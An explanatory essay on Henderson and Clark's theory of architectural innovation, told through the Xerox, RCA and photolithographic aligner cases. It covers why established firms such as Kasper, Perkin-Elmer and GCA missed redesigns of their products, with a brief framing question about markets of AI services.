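# Architectural innovation: why established firms miss redesigns of the whole product, and whether AI services would miss them too

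## What is an architectural innovation?

An architectural innovation changes how the parts of a product work together but leaves the parts themselves largely unchanged. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark introduced the term in *Architectural Innovation* (1990) to explain why established firms sometimes lose their markets to products that contain almost nothing new. Most earlier writers had sorted innovations into two kinds. Incremental innovations refine an existing design and tend to help the firms that already sell it. Radical innovations rest on different scientific or engineering principles and often let new firms in. Henderson and Clark knew of cases that these two categories didn't explain, in which a modest technical change had badly damaged a strong firm.

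### Two firms that already had the technology

Xerox pioneered the plain-paper copier. In the mid-1970s it faced competitors whose copiers were much smaller and more reliable. These machines required little new science or engineering, and Xerox had invented the core technologies. Xerox still took almost eight years of false starts to bring out a competitive product, and Henderson and Clark report that it lost half its market share in that time. The Japanese makers Canon, Ricoh and Minolta were selling simple, small machines in the United States at lower prices than Xerox's sophisticated ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xerox Offers Firms a Lesson Worth Copying*.

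The market-share figure may partly reflect Xerox's loss of legal protection in the same years. The online publication ProMarket puts Xerox's share close to 95% in 1972, when the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, accused it of monopolising the market through its patents and pricing. Xerox settled in 1975 and had to license all its copier patents to other firms. According to Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026), the economist Robin Mamrak finds that opening an incumbent's patents can promote follow-on innovation where patents were the main barrier and the entrants were well placed to use them. A firm with 95% of a market will probably lose market share when it has to license its patents, whatever the design of its copiers. The eight years Xerox took to build a good small copier are better evidence, because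 a licensing order does not explain why the inventor of the technology took so long.

In the second, older case, engineers at RCA's corporate research centre built a prototype portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s. RCA was accomplished in its technology (transistors, radio circuits, speakers, tuning devices) but saw little reason to pursue a product that looked inferior. Sony, then small and fairly new, used the transistor radio to enter the American market. RCA remained a follower even after Sony's success was obvious, while Sony improved the sound and added FM. For many years Sony built these radios with technology licensed from RCA.

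The radio example fits even though at least one part was new, since a transistor works on a different principle from the vacuum tube it replaced. The transistor was not new to RCA, which had the knowledge of the parts and still could not match the product. Both stories come from earlier work by Clark, and Henderson and Clark give each a paragraph to introduce the problem. Their main evidence concerns the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that print circuit patterns on silicon.

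### Parts, links and two kinds of knowledge

Henderson and Clark define a component as a physically distinct portion of a product that performs a well-defined function and embodies a "core design concept", the basic idea by which the part does its job. Their running example is a room fan, whose main components are the blade, the motor, the blade guard, the control system and the housing. A designer could power the blade in several ways, and choosing an electric motor settles the core concept. The particular motor inside the fan is one physical version of that concept. The product's architecture is the way its components are linked and work together.

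A firm needs two kinds of knowledge to build a fan. Component knowledge covers each part and how to make it. Architectural knowledge covers how the parts affect one another, such as how a heavier motor changes the load the housing has to bear. An innovation can disrupt either kind of knowledge, both, or neither, so there are four types of innovation.

| | Basic design ideas stay | Basic design ideas change |
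|---|---|---|
| **Links between parts stay** | Incremental: better blades for a ceiling fan | Modular: a digital dialling device replaces an analogue one in a telephone |
| **Links between parts change** | Architectural: a portable fan | Radical: central air conditioning |

A firm that makes large electric ceiling fans, with hidden motors insulated to keep them quiet, can design better blades or a more powerful motor and all its knowledge stays useful. Central air conditioning is a serious and obvious threat to the firm because it makes most of that knowledge useless. Its compressors, refrigerants and controls involve whole technical disciplines that the firm has never practised.

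The portable fan is a harder case. It has a blade, a motor and a control system, much as before, but the motor now sits in the room beside the blade, and the whole fan is small. The size of the motor, the dimensions of the blade and the amount of air the fan can move therefore constrain each other in new ways. Shrinking the fan probably also creates a new relation between the blade's performance and the weight of the housing. The firm's engineers already know most of what they need, but some of their other knowledge will now mislead them, and they have to work out what still applies.

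The parts can change in an architectural innovation, as long as the basic idea behind each one stays the same. Often a change in one part, perhaps only in its size, creates new interactions among the parts.

The telephone stands in the table because Henderson and Clark give no fan example of a modular innovation, and even the telephone qualifies only to the degree that a maker can simply swap one dialling device for another. Henderson (2020), in *Innovation in the 21st Century*, supplies a fuller case. The first digital cameras were essentially conventional cameras with an electronic image sensor where the film had been. Kodak, the dominant firm in conventional photography, was an early pioneer of them and led the market for several years. Putting cameras into phones was the architectural step, and it rearranged the industry along with the product. (She calls the sensor a "radical innovation",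 which is true of the part. In the 1990 scheme a radically new part in an old arrangement makes a modular innovation.)

Henderson and Clark meant their grid to suggest that one innovation may be more architectural than another, and they expressly did not claim that innovations divide neatly into four types. The transistor radio shows why this is sensible. But without sharp boundaries between the types, an analyst who already knows that an innovation ruined a leading firm can call it architectural afterwards. In a fair test, the analyst would establish whether and how the links between components changed before considering how the firm fared.

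### Why firms stop studying other arrangements

An experienced firm must have understood the links between components once in order to build the product, so the classification alone does not explain why the firm should be weak on them. The explanation starts with the dominant design, the architecture and set of components that an industry comes to take for granted. *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) traces the idea to studies of the car industry that William Abernathy and James Utterback published in 1978.

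Early cars had petrol, electric or steam engines, steering wheels or tillers, and wooden or metal bodies. In such a period, a firm has to learn about both the parts and the ways of combining them, because nobody yet knows which combination will sell. Then one combination becomes widely accepted, often because it can be produced on a large scale or because buyers benefit from using what others use. The accepted design for cars had a petrol engine mounted on a frame rather than on the axles, and the engine drove the wheels through a transmission and drive train.

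After that, engineers did not reconsider the petrol engine each time they designed a car. Competitors all sold much the same arrangement of parts, so they competed on the quality of those parts, and money spent on improving a petrol engine brought a better return than money spent on steam. Henderson and Clark explain the general pattern by a firm's limited attention. Before the dominant design, a successful firm learns a little about many possible designs. Afterwards it learns a great deal about one and stops investigating how else the established parts might fit together. Its old knowledge of how the parts link survives as working habits, such as who talks to whom, that nobody has a reason to examine. This is efficient while the design lasts.

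It is less certain how often dominant designs last. Murmann and Frenken reviewed the empirical studies and found that scholars disagreed about what causes a dominant design, and even about whether it is a cause or a consequence of how an industry evolves. In some of the industries they tabulate, the design held only for a while (from 1933 to 1942 in aircraft and from 1937 to 1949 in motorcycles), and variety otherwise increased. Firms in such industries have more reason to keep several arrangements in mind, so one cannot assume that firms in a given industry neglect alternatives.

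Scholars also disagreed about the level at which to look for a dominant design. The word "component" raises the same difficulty because products nest inside one another. A disc drive is a whole product to the firm that makes it and a single part to the firm that builds the computer. A rearrangement inside the drive can therefore be an architectural innovation for the drive maker but only a component improvement for the computer maker.

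### Modular and integral products

Some products are much easier to change one part at a time than others. Ulrich (1995), in *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, explains the difference with a cargo trailer, whose cargo box sits on a bed. In one design, the box and bed are joined through an interface, a set of agreed rules for how two components connect and exchange things. These rules cover the dimensions of the surfaces that touch, the positions and sizes of the bolt holes, and the greatest force the joint should have to take. In another design, the box grips the bed in a slot cut to the bed's thickness. Ulrich calls these parts coupled, because if the maker thickens the bed to carry heavier loads, the box has to change too.

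In a modular architecture, each component does one job and the interfaces between components are not coupled, so a firm can change one component without changing the others. In an integral architecture, jobs are spread across several components, or the components are coupled, so changing one requires changing others. Most real products mix the two. Modularity lets a firm offer variety with fewer types of component. In Ulrich's example, 12 types are enough to build 108 versions of a modular trailer, while an integral trailer needs 73 types to offer the same range.

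The terms "modular innovation" and "modular architecture" are easy to confuse. A modular innovation puts a new kind of part into an existing arrangement, whereas a modular architecture is a lasting property of a product. Fixed interfaces make it easier to fit a new part, but somebody may also find a better arrangement for a modular product, and that would be an architectural innovation. Ulrich warns that firms with modular products may find architectural innovation particularly hard, because dividing the work among specialists risks creating organisational barriers to it. His evidence is Henderson and Clark's aligner study, so the warning does not independently confirm their finding.

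An integral product, whose parts are tightly coupled, is different from a vertically integrated firm, which owns several stages of production. A firm can own every stage and still build its product from interchangeable modules, or it can buy tightly coupled parts from outside suppliers and coordinate their redesign. Ulrich left open whether vertically integrated firms design more modular products or less modular ones.

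Later research suggests that ownership and architecture are related but distinct. *Innovation, Modularity, and Vertical Deintegration*, a study of the early American car industry, found that vertical integration declined as modularity increased, and that firms in the higher market segments, which used more distinctive parts, were more integrated than firms selling cheaper cars. Press and Geipel (2010), in *Vanishing hands?*, treat the two as separate variables and compare integrated and disintegrated production at different degrees of modularity. In their theoretical model, disintegration improves the quality of nearly modular products. MacDuffie (2013) rejects the stronger view that modular products must lead to a scattered supply chain. A firm that outsources a task still has to coordinate with the supplier, and that work can reveal unexpected dependencies and lead the firm to take part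 of the task back.

### One organisation or many suppliers

Henderson and Clark limited their claim to manufactured products that are sold to an end user and designed, engineered and made by a single organisation. Later users of the term do not always repeat this limit. The explanation depends on it, because the unexamined knowledge of how components link together is part of one firm's working habits. Where separate suppliers each make one component, that knowledge may be held by a buyer who assembles the parts, recorded in published interface rules, or held by no one. The neglect could be worse in such a market, since no supplier is responsible for studying the whole product, or milder, since a newcomer can try a different arrangement without first reorganising anyone.

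Henderson writes that researchers have since applied the concept successfully to the architecture of entire industries. This shows that the concept is useful for describing change at that scale, but not that a market of suppliers overlooks new arrangements for the same reasons as a single firm, or as often. Extending the 1990 finding to such a market requires a separate argument. That argument is needed to judge whether an economy of separately built AI services, each performing a bounded task for users or for other systems, would overlook an integrated design that outperforms them.

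## What happened to the makers of photolithographic aligners?

Makers of photolithographic aligners released five generations of machines between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, though the basic technology hardly changed. A different firm led sales of each generation. The industry therefore suited Henderson and Clark, who wanted to study firms that knew the parts of a new product well but still failed to build a good one.

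### How an aligner prints a circuit

A chip maker coats a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, with resist, a chemical that changes when light falls on it. Light then shines through a mask, a plate patterned for one layer of the circuit, and alters the resist wherever the mask lets it through. A solvent removes the altered resist (or, with some resists, the unaltered resist), and the chip maker etches the bare surface or deposits new material on it. The earliest chips usually needed about eight rounds of this, according to Invention & Technology's *The Near Impossibility Of Making A Microchip*, and by 1990 some devices needed as many as twenty. Each layer has to lie exactly over the one before.

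The aligner positions the mask relative to the wafer, holds both in place and exposes the resist. Buyers judge it by its minimum feature size (the smallest pattern it can print), its yield (the share of the output that is usable) and the number of wafers it can handle in a given time. The first aligners printed features of about 15 to 20 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). By 1990 some could print features smaller than half a micron.

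All of these machines used visible light to carry the image of the mask, a lens or other device to focus it, a visible-light alignment system, and a mechanical system to hold the mask and wafer. Henderson and Clark treat these as the product's core design concepts. Aligners that used X-rays or electron beams would have been radical innovations, and some firms spent heavily on them. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) puts IBM's investment in X-ray lithography alone at more than a billion dollars. But optical machines still dominated production, so the aligner makers that lost their markets lost them to rivals using the same basic technology.

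### The field study

Over two years, Henderson and Clark collected research and development costs and sales revenue for every product development project in the industry from 1962, when work on the first commercial aligner began, to 1986. They then contacted at least one member of each project's team. Between March 1987 and May 1988 they interviewed more than a hundred people, mostly for about two hours each, and consulted the firms' internal records where they could. They tried to reach the senior design engineer on each project and a senior marketing executive at each firm, and also spoke to chief executives, service managers and university scientists.

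To check the results, they sent a short history of each firm's projects to everyone they had interviewed and to others who knew the firm well, then discussed its accuracy with them by phone. People who knew the technology in detail corrected a separate technical history in the same way.

These checks make the record of who built what, and when, fairly trustworthy. They protect less against hindsight, because the people interviewed in 1987 and the people who checked their accounts all knew which firms had lost. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because aligner makers were much smaller and innovated much faster than firms in the industries where Clark had developed the idea, and partly because it offered several examples of architectural innovation affecting established firms. Because the industry was chosen partly for these examples, the study can explain how such failures happen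 but not how common they are.

### Five generations of machine

A contact aligner presses the mask against the wafer, so that the mask casts a sharp shadow on the resist. The pressing also damages both surfaces. Specks of dirt caught between them spoil the wafer and scratch the mask, and the scratch then appears on every later wafer. Chip makers such as Texas Instruments used a mask six to ten times and threw it away, as a former engineer recalled to Invention & Technology. The firm Kulicke and Soffa introduced the first commercially successful contact aligner in 1965 and had almost the whole of a very small market for years, but by 1974 Cobilt and Kasper had replaced it. (Henderson and Clark's dates don't quite fit together here. They give Kulicke and Soffa nearly 100% of the market for nine years, yet they also report that Kasper supplied about half of all contact aligners by 1973.)

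A proximity aligner holds the mask a small distance above the wafer. The gap protects both surfaces and improves yield, but light spreads as it crosses the gap, so the pattern loses some fine detail. The most important links are between the mechanism that sets the gap and the other components, because together they determine how accurate and stable the gap is.

Perkin-Elmer's scanning projection aligner, or scanner, used mirrors to project an image of the mask onto the wafer one narrow strip at a time. The mask could now stay well away from the wafer, and performance depended on how the optics worked with the rest of the machine.

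A stepper projects the mask's image through a glass lens onto one small area of the wafer, moves the wafer along and repeats the exposure. The time each wafer takes depends on the area the lens covers and the energy the light source delivers, so designers have to consider the lens and the source together. The wavelength of the light and the size of the lens together determine the margin for error in focusing. The stage, which moves the wafer, has to work closely with the alignment system because each step could put the pattern in the wrong place.

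The second generation of steppers had larger lenses and aligned the wafer separately at each site. Speed came to depend on calibration and the machine's stability. Designers controlled image distortion largely through the relation between the lens and the mechanical system.

The table gives Henderson and Clark's figures for each firm's percentage share of inflation-adjusted sales over the whole period from 1962 to 1986.

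| | Contact | Proximity | Scanner | First stepper | Second stepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cobilt** | 44 | – | under 1 | – | – |
| **Kasper** | 17 | 8 | – | 7 | – |
| **Canon** | – | 67 | 21 | 9 | – |
| **Perkin-Elmer** | – | – | 78 | 10 | under 1 |
| **GCA** | – | – | – | 55 | 12 |
| **Nikon** | – | – | – | – | 70 |

Henderson and Clark warn that these shares are distorted because all five kinds of machine were still on sale in 1986. The distortion is especially severe for the second-generation steppers, which were still new, so Nikon's 70% is the least settled figure in the table. Kasper's 17% probably understates its earlier strength, because contact aligners kept selling after Kasper left the industry in 1981.

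Perkin-Elmer had 78% of the market for scanners but only 10% of the market for first-generation steppers. GCA had 55% of the market for those steppers but only 12% for the next kind. In nearly every case, according to Henderson and Clark, the established firm fell behind despite investing heavily in the new generation.

Henderson and Clark also write that each wave of architectural innovation brought a new entrant to the leadership of the industry. This claim is too strong for the proximity aligner. Canon's version came into general use only in the late 1970s, after Perkin-Elmer had entered with its scanner in 1974 and quickly become the largest firm. Canon led sales of proximity aligners but not of aligners as a whole. It also can't have lost its lead to the scanner, because the scanner came first. The scanner hurt the makers of contact aligners. Ed Segal, who worked at Cobilt, recalled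 in interviews summarised by SemiWiki that the company's attempt to build its own projection aligner was "a very big failure".

Some of these changes, too, may not have been mainly architectural. Contact printing uses no optics between mask and wafer, according to TU Wien's description of the method, so the scanner's mirrors were a substantial new component as well as part of a new arrangement. Henderson and Clark can count the core concepts as unchanged because they define one of them broadly, as "a lens or other device" for focusing the image. The move from contact to proximity printing, which they describe in most detail, is a better example of architectural change because the two kinds of machine contained almost the same parts.

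### Kasper and the gap

When light passes the edge of an opening in the mask, it spreads, and the further it travels before reaching the resist, the more the image blurs. City University of Hong Kong's *Lithography*, a course text, gives a rough formula for the narrowest line that a proximity aligner can print:

narrowest line ≈ √(wavelength × gap)

The gap here includes the thickness of the resist. For light with a wavelength of 0.4 microns, a gap of 10 microns gives a narrowest line of √(0.4 × 10), or 2 microns, and a gap of 20 microns gives about 2.8 microns. TU Wien multiplies these widths by a factor of 1 to 2, depending on the resist process, so the actual widths may be up to twice as large, but their ratio stays the same.

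Suppose the mask tilts slightly, so that the gap is 10 microns at one side of the wafer and 20 at the other. Chips that need 2-micron lines will then print properly only near the side with the smaller gap. The same error has a larger effect when the intended gap is smaller. An error of 2 microns widens the narrowest line by about 5% if the gap is 20 microns, but by about 15% if the gap is 6 microns. Canon's aligners held the mask about 5 microns above the resist, according to the Chip History Center. With a micron of resist underneath, the formula gives lines of about 1.5 microns, but only if the machine keeps the gap the same across the whole wafer.

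In a contact aligner, the gap-setting mechanism only has to separate the mask from the wafer while the operator lines them up. The two surfaces then come together, and their contact keeps them parallel during the exposure without the mechanism, so its accuracy has very little effect on the printed pattern.

In a proximity aligner, the mechanism that holds the mask has to bring it to exactly the right height and keep it parallel to the wafer without anything to rest it on. Its accuracy depends as much on how it fits into the rest of the machine as on its own design. For example, if the frame bent a little, even an excellent mechanism would hold the mask in the wrong place. So an engineer who moves from contact to proximity printing needs new component knowledge to build a better mechanism, and new architectural knowledge to work out how the other parts disturb it.

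Kasper Instruments seemed well placed to do both. The firm started in 1968 and was small but profitable by 1973. In those five years its designers reduced the minimum feature size of its contact aligners from 15 microns to 5. In 1973 it was also the first firm to sell a contact aligner that could work in proximity mode, several years before Canon's machine became popular.

Nearly half the aligners that Kasper sold from 1974 onwards had this capability, but customers rarely used it. Kasper had managed the new machine as a routine addition to its product line. Its engineers slightly modified the contact aligner's gap-setting mechanism, and the result was not accurate or stable enough.

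Customers complained about the accuracy of the gap. A misaligned pattern can come from the gap-setting mechanism or from distortions that arise while the chip maker processes the wafer. Kasper believed that processing had caused most of the trouble with its contact aligners, so it blamed processing again. It was sure the mechanism was adequate and spent very little time improving it.

This conclusion was less foolish than it now appears. In 1973, the year Kasper introduced its proximity feature, Perkin-Elmer showed potential customers sample wafers from its new scanner, and several customers were appalled by what they saw under the microscope. According to Invention & Technology, the fault was in how Perkin-Elmer had processed the resist, and the electronics firm Raytheon sent someone to teach it the correct method. An aligner maker that blamed processing for bad wafers could therefore be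 right. Kasper went wrong by applying the same assumption to a machine in which the gap mattered during exposure, and by not checking it against the complaints.

In the other incident, a team at Kasper evaluated Canon's new proximity aligner and called it "merely a copy" of Kasper's own. The two machines looked much alike and had the same components. But the team judged Canon's aligner by criteria that Kasper had developed for contact aligners, in which the gap-setting mechanism hardly matters, so it did not notice that Canon had redesigned that mechanism. This is the study's best evidence for a failure of recognition, because the engineers had set out to assess the rival machine and still missed the feature that made it better.

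Canon's 1979 aligner was an automated version of a technology that Perkin-Elmer's scanner had already made obsolete, according to *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers* (Pieczulewski, 1995). It was still good enough that many chip makers bought it instead of the more expensive scanners and steppers.

Kasper's sales fell steadily until the company left the industry. Henderson and Clark acknowledge that Kasper also struggled to design an accurate automatic alignment system, run a high-volume factory and keep its top managers. They consider the loss of useful architectural knowledge a critical factor in the decline, but they do not separate its effect from those of the other problems.

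### Perkin-Elmer and the stepper

Perkin-Elmer, an optical-instrument company, had won its lead by solving a problem in how optics and mechanics fit together. In 1967 the US Air Force gave it a contract to build a projector that would print chips without the mask touching the wafer. Its first attempt used 16 lens elements and worked with only a narrow band of ultraviolet light, so it wasted most of the output of a 1,000-watt lamp. Abe Offner, an optical designer at the company, then found that two curved mirrors could produce a sharp image in a thin ring. A machine that could scan the mask through a section of that ring would not need to print it all at once.

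In Offner's original layout, the mask and wafer had to move in opposite directions at the same speed, with their movements matched to within less than a micron. The engineers Dave Markle and Jere Buckley considered adding two flat mirrors, which would let the mask and wafer face each other on a single carriage. But the mirrors reversed the image. If something knocked the carriage sideways, the mask's image would shift one way and the wafer the other, leaving a kink in the printed line.

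Markle replaced one of the flat mirrors with a pair of mirrors joined at a right angle. The additional reflection turned the image back the right way round, so a sideways knock no longer mattered as long as the mask and wafer moved together. This removed the most difficult requirement on the mechanical system. The carriage didn't even have to travel in a straight line, so it could swing on a simple, reliable bearing, and the company avoided building an expensive carriage that floated on air over a granite slab.

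Texas Instruments bought the first of these scanners in 1974 for $98,000. In 1975 a consulting firm estimated that switching from contact printing to the scanners raised the share of usable chips from 75% to 90% for small logic chips, and from 30% to 65% for the larger chips in pocket calculators. By the early 1980s chip makers were using more than 2,000 of the machines.

When steppers appeared in the late 1970s, Perkin-Elmer's engineers compared them with scanners. According to Henderson and Clark, the engineers accurately forecast the progress of the individual components in both systems, but failed to see how better resists, better lenses and other component improvements would work together to give the stepper a decisive advantage.

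Henderson's 1994 paper, which draws on the same field study, contains the formulas needed to see how this could happen. The finest detail that a projection system can print is

resolution = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on such things as the lens's optical characteristics and the chemistry of the resist. A smaller value for resolution means finer detail. A larger lens therefore helps, but it reduces the depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer's surface within which the image stays sharp:

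depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ (numerical aperture)²

The mirrors in a scanner made it very difficult to raise the numerical aperture above 0.167. With the usual light, which had a wavelength of 0.436 microns, and k equal to 1, a scanner could print details as small as 2.6 microns and had a depth of focus of about 7.8 microns. Chip makers in the early 1980s wanted a depth of focus about three times the resolution, to leave room for error, and the scanner just met that requirement.

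A stepper lens with a numerical aperture of 0.43, one of the values Henderson uses for later lenses, improves the resolution to about 1 micron but reduces the depth of focus to 1.2 microns. The depth of focus should have been 3 microns by the chip makers' rule, so a forecaster who predicted the new lens correctly could still have dismissed it as unusable.

Better resists and tighter process control later brought k down to about 0.8 in production. In a scanner with no other changes, this would improve the resolution only from 2.6 microns to 2.1. In the stepper with the larger lens, it improves the resolution to 0.8 microns and leaves the depth of focus at 1.2, so it also makes the shallow focus easier to tolerate. Chip makers also learned to work with a depth of focus roughly equal to the resolution. The larger lens was worth much more with these changes than without them, which separate forecasts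 for each component would not have shown.

Henderson does not report that Perkin-Elmer's engineers made this calculation. She says experts across the industry believed numerical apertures would stay near 0.167, partly because they assumed aligners would still be built like scanners. The only direct evidence about Perkin-Elmer is a few sentences in the 1990 paper, far less than there is for Kasper. If outside experts shared Perkin-Elmer's view of the future, its mistake may have had less to do with its own habits than the paper implies.

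The stepper also did not displace the scanner quickly. In 1982, four years after steppers went on sale, Perkin-Elmer led the world market for lithography equipment with 32.6% of sales, followed by Canon with 15.8%, according to Pieczulewski.

### GCA and Nikon

GCA's stepper grew out of the photo-repeater, a camera that makes masks by printing the same small pattern again and again across them, according to Chip History Center's *GCA*. Bill Tobey saw that a modified version could print directly onto wafers. GCA began selling the stepper in 1978, according to Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Reduction Projection Exposure System (Stepper)*. GCA took the lead from Perkin-Elmer with this machine. According to the Chip History Center, its accuracy in placing one layer over another finally persuaded buyers.

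Nikon had sold special lenses to GCA for its photo-repeaters. In Addison's *Oral History Interview Shoichiro Yoshida*, the engineer who led the design of Nikon's stepper explains that the company had most of the necessary skills before it started. Yoshida had spent about ten years on a machine that cut more than a thousand parallel grooves per millimetre into glass, and then worked on instruments that used lasers to measure masks. Nikon took the stepper's lens technology from its printing lenses, and the mechanical parts and controls from its measuring machines. Its first stepper went to a Japanese research consortium in 1978, and a commercial model followed in 1980. Nikon then stopped selling its lenses to other firms.

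Yoshida names three selling points. The machine measured position with a laser to within 0.1 microns, it aligned wafers automatically, and its lens reduced the image on the mask by a factor of five, where earlier steppers reduced it by a factor of ten. The lens let Nikon print 15 by 15 millimetres at each step instead of 10 by 10, which is 2.25 times the area. A four-inch wafer would need roughly 36 exposures instead of 80, ignoring the incomplete squares around the edge.

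GCA at first dismissed the Nikon stepper as a copy of its own design, much as Kasper had dismissed Canon's aligner. But it still had difficulties after it had fully recognised the threat. GCA had organised its engineers by component, and its departments communicated along lines that followed the structure of the first-generation machine. Its engineers could push each component to its limits, but they had great difficulty understanding how Nikon achieved better performance. Nikon had changed how the optical system fitted into the rest of the aligner, and few people at GCA were responsible for studying such interactions. GCA's own second-generation steppers did not perform as the market demanded.

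Yoshida's recollections support only part of this explanation. He worked on both optics and precision mechanics and was responsible for the concept of the whole machine, so Nikon did have someone whose job included the links between them. But the advantage he describes at greatest length is a better lens, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Development and Commercialization of Steppers (Nikon and Canon)* likewise emphasises the larger area that the new lenses could expose. When Addison asked him why GCA and other American stepper makers had failed, he replied that the United States had no specialised optical manufacturers able to produce in volume. He said nothing about how GCA organised its engineers, but he was a competitor speaking more than twenty years later and would not necessarily have known. Still, a firm that couldn't obtain an equally good lens would have been at a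 disadvantage even if its engineers had fully understood the architecture.

Nikon's lead was also recent when the study's data ended. Pieczulewski reports that GCA and Nikon had almost equal shares of the world stepper market in 1985, one year before the last sales in Henderson and Clark's table.

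## How do skilled engineers overlook a change in the links between parts?

Kasper's engineers examined Canon's aligner and mistook it for a copy of their own machine. Henderson and Clark explain such mistakes without assuming that the engineers were careless or unskilled. They argue that when a firm has built one design for years, its knowledge of the links between parts becomes embedded in its communication channels (who talks to whom), information filters (what people treat as worth noticing) and problem-solving strategies (what they try first). The knowledge is then no longer a set of facts that somebody could look up and correct.

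### How a fan maker stores what it knows

Suppose a firm makes room fans, and the industry has settled on one design. The firm sets up a group for each part that needs designing, such as the blade and the motor. It has learned that the blade and the motor strongly affect each other, so those two groups report to the same supervisor and meet every week. Informal channels also form as people learn which colleague to call about which problem. An engineer who joins ten years later goes to the weekly meeting without needing to know why it exists. The meeting now carries part of the firm's architectural knowledge, as does the absence of meetings between groups whose parts have never affected each other.

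Engineers learn to filter the information that passes through these channels. The people who design the fan's controls may begin by asking the motor designers about everything. They learn that they need to know a lot about the motor's power and torque (its turning force) and almost nothing about its materials, so they stop asking about materials, and their conversations become shorter and more precise. If the materials start to matter, the control designers will probably be slow to notice, even if the motor designers mention it.

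Engineers develop strategies by solving the same problem repeatedly. If earlier projects showed that the best way to make a fan quieter is to work on how the motor and the housing interact, engineers will start there next time rather than reconsider every possible source of noise.

A firm of any size needs such shortcuts. The computer scientist Melvin Conway (1968) points out in *How Do Committees Invent?* that the number of possible communication paths in an organisation is roughly half the square of the number of people. Ten engineers have about 50 possible pairings, and a hundred have about 5,000. Most of those pairs have to avoid talking to each other if anyone is to get work done, and under a stable design the firm has learned which pairs don't need to talk.

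Henderson and Clark compare using knowledge of the links to riding a bicycle, which people do well without analysing it. Knowledge of the components stays more explicit because the firm is still trying to improve them. Engineers argue about blade shapes and test new ones, but nobody has a reason to ask why the blade group meets the motor group. In her 2020 essay, Henderson adds that knowledge of the links also ends up in mental models and incentives. She observes that most people in most firms know a great deal about their own jobs and relatively little about what goes on elsewhere.

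The fan maker is imaginary, and Henderson and Clark acknowledge assuming that a firm's knowledge comes to match the structure of its product and that knowledge held in habits becomes hard to change. They left later research to study channels, filters and strategies in detail and to find out how far firms can avoid the problem.

### When the new design looks like the old one

Now a rival brings out a portable fan. The motor and blade designers still meet every week and see no sign of a problem, but they may be discussing the wrong things. For example, they are used to settling speed and torque, but the motor's weight now matters too because the customer has to carry the fan. Henderson and Clark think a firm may notice such a mistake only when the design fails badly or causes unexpected trouble.

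People tend to fit bad news into a pattern they already know. If customers complain that the portable fan is noisy, the engineers will look at the motor and the housing, since that is where the noise came from before. Kasper similarly blamed wafer processing for the faults of its proximity aligner.

A firm can more easily see what it doesn't know when an innovation is radical. If the fan maker decides to sell central air conditioning, it will discover that it lacks expertise as soon as a manager looks for somebody to work on the refrigerants. With the portable fan, the manager can assign every task to an existing group, so the firm can mistakenly believe that it understands the new product.

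The jet engine complicates this contrast. According to Henderson and Clark, established aircraft makers knew they would need expertise in jet engines, and the effects on the airframe (the body and wings of the plane) at first seemed important but straightforward. But the makers failed to understand how the jet would change the interactions between the engine and the rest of the plane. Henderson and Clark count this failure among the reasons Boeing came to lead the industry.

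This example doesn't quite fit Henderson and Clark's explanation. They write that when the core concepts of a product change, it is "immediately obvious" that the old knowledge of how its parts interact is obsolete. A jet engine works on a different principle from a piston engine that turns a propeller, yet the aircraft makers did not find the consequences obvious. A firm faced with a new kind of part probably realizes that it doesn't understand that part, but whether it also re-examines the links between parts may depend on how much else is new. A fan maker that moves into air conditioning has to replace nearly everything, whereas an aircraft maker still had to design wings, a fuselage and a tail, and its engineers already knew how. Henderson and Clark give the episode one short paragraph, drawn from other people's histories, so it can't settle the matter.

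### When the firm knows and still struggles

A firm that recognises an architectural innovation still has to learn how to build it. Its engineers have to stop refining a familiar arrangement and start searching among unfamiliar ones, and Henderson and Clark report that many organisations find this switch difficult. A new entrant has to learn about the architecture too, but it can set up its groups and meetings to suit the new design, while the established firm already has groups and meetings that suit the old one.

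The established firm can't abolish all its old habits, because much of the knowledge in them is still correct. The fan maker's control designers still need to know about torque, and its blade and motor groups still need to meet. A few of the firm's hundreds of habits now mislead its engineers, but those few look the same as the rest. Building a new organisation is expensive and causes friction, so managers are tempted to adjust the old one instead, and they may adjust the wrong parts. GCA was in this position after it recognised the threat from Nikon.

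Firms often pursue radical innovation by buying another company or setting up a separate unit, away from their established habits. Henderson's 2020 essay explains why this works less well for architectural innovation, which requires the firm's existing skills and assets in a different arrangement. A unit cut off from the parent would lose the parent's main advantage.

Henderson and Clark's best illustration comes from the car industry. In the 1970s car makers began to use high-strength low-alloy steel, which allowed thinner and lighter body panels. One company's body engineers used their traditional methods to design a hood in the new steel. In tests, the hood resonated with the engine's vibrations. The engineers investigated and found that these methods worked well with traditional steel, although no one quite knew why.

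Henderson and Clark do not give the physical cause. A likely one is that the new steel was stronger than ordinary steel but no stiffer. Every panel has a natural frequency, at which it vibrates most readily. For a flat panel of a given size, stiffness and density, this frequency is proportional to thickness, so a panel 20% thinner has a natural frequency 20% lower. That could bring a hood within the range of the engine's vibrations. If so, a traditional hood that was thick enough to be strong was also stiff enough not to shake, and the body engineers' method relied on a link between hood and engine that they had never needed to think about or write down.

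The case shows how hard it is to identify the habits that need changing, because people who don't know why a method works can't predict where it will fail. The outcome was fairly mild, since the car maker found the fault during testing and a shaking hood is difficult to blame on anything else. Kasper, by contrast, heard about its fault from customers and had a plausible alternative explanation. How long a firm stays mistaken probably depends a good deal on whether it tests the whole product early and whether it can blame the fault on a familiar cause.

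### Conway's law

Conway had described a related constraint more than twenty years earlier. He argued that an organisation will produce designs whose structure copies its own communication structure. If two parts of a finished system exchange something, the groups that designed them must have communicated to agree on an interface, while groups whose parts exchange nothing had nothing to negotiate. So a diagram of the system, with points for the parts and lines for the connections, will match a diagram of the groups that designed it, except that several parts designed by one group become a single point in the second diagram.

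In one of his examples, a contract research organisation had eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate a programming language into instructions a computer can run. It assigned five to the COBOL compiler and three to the ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

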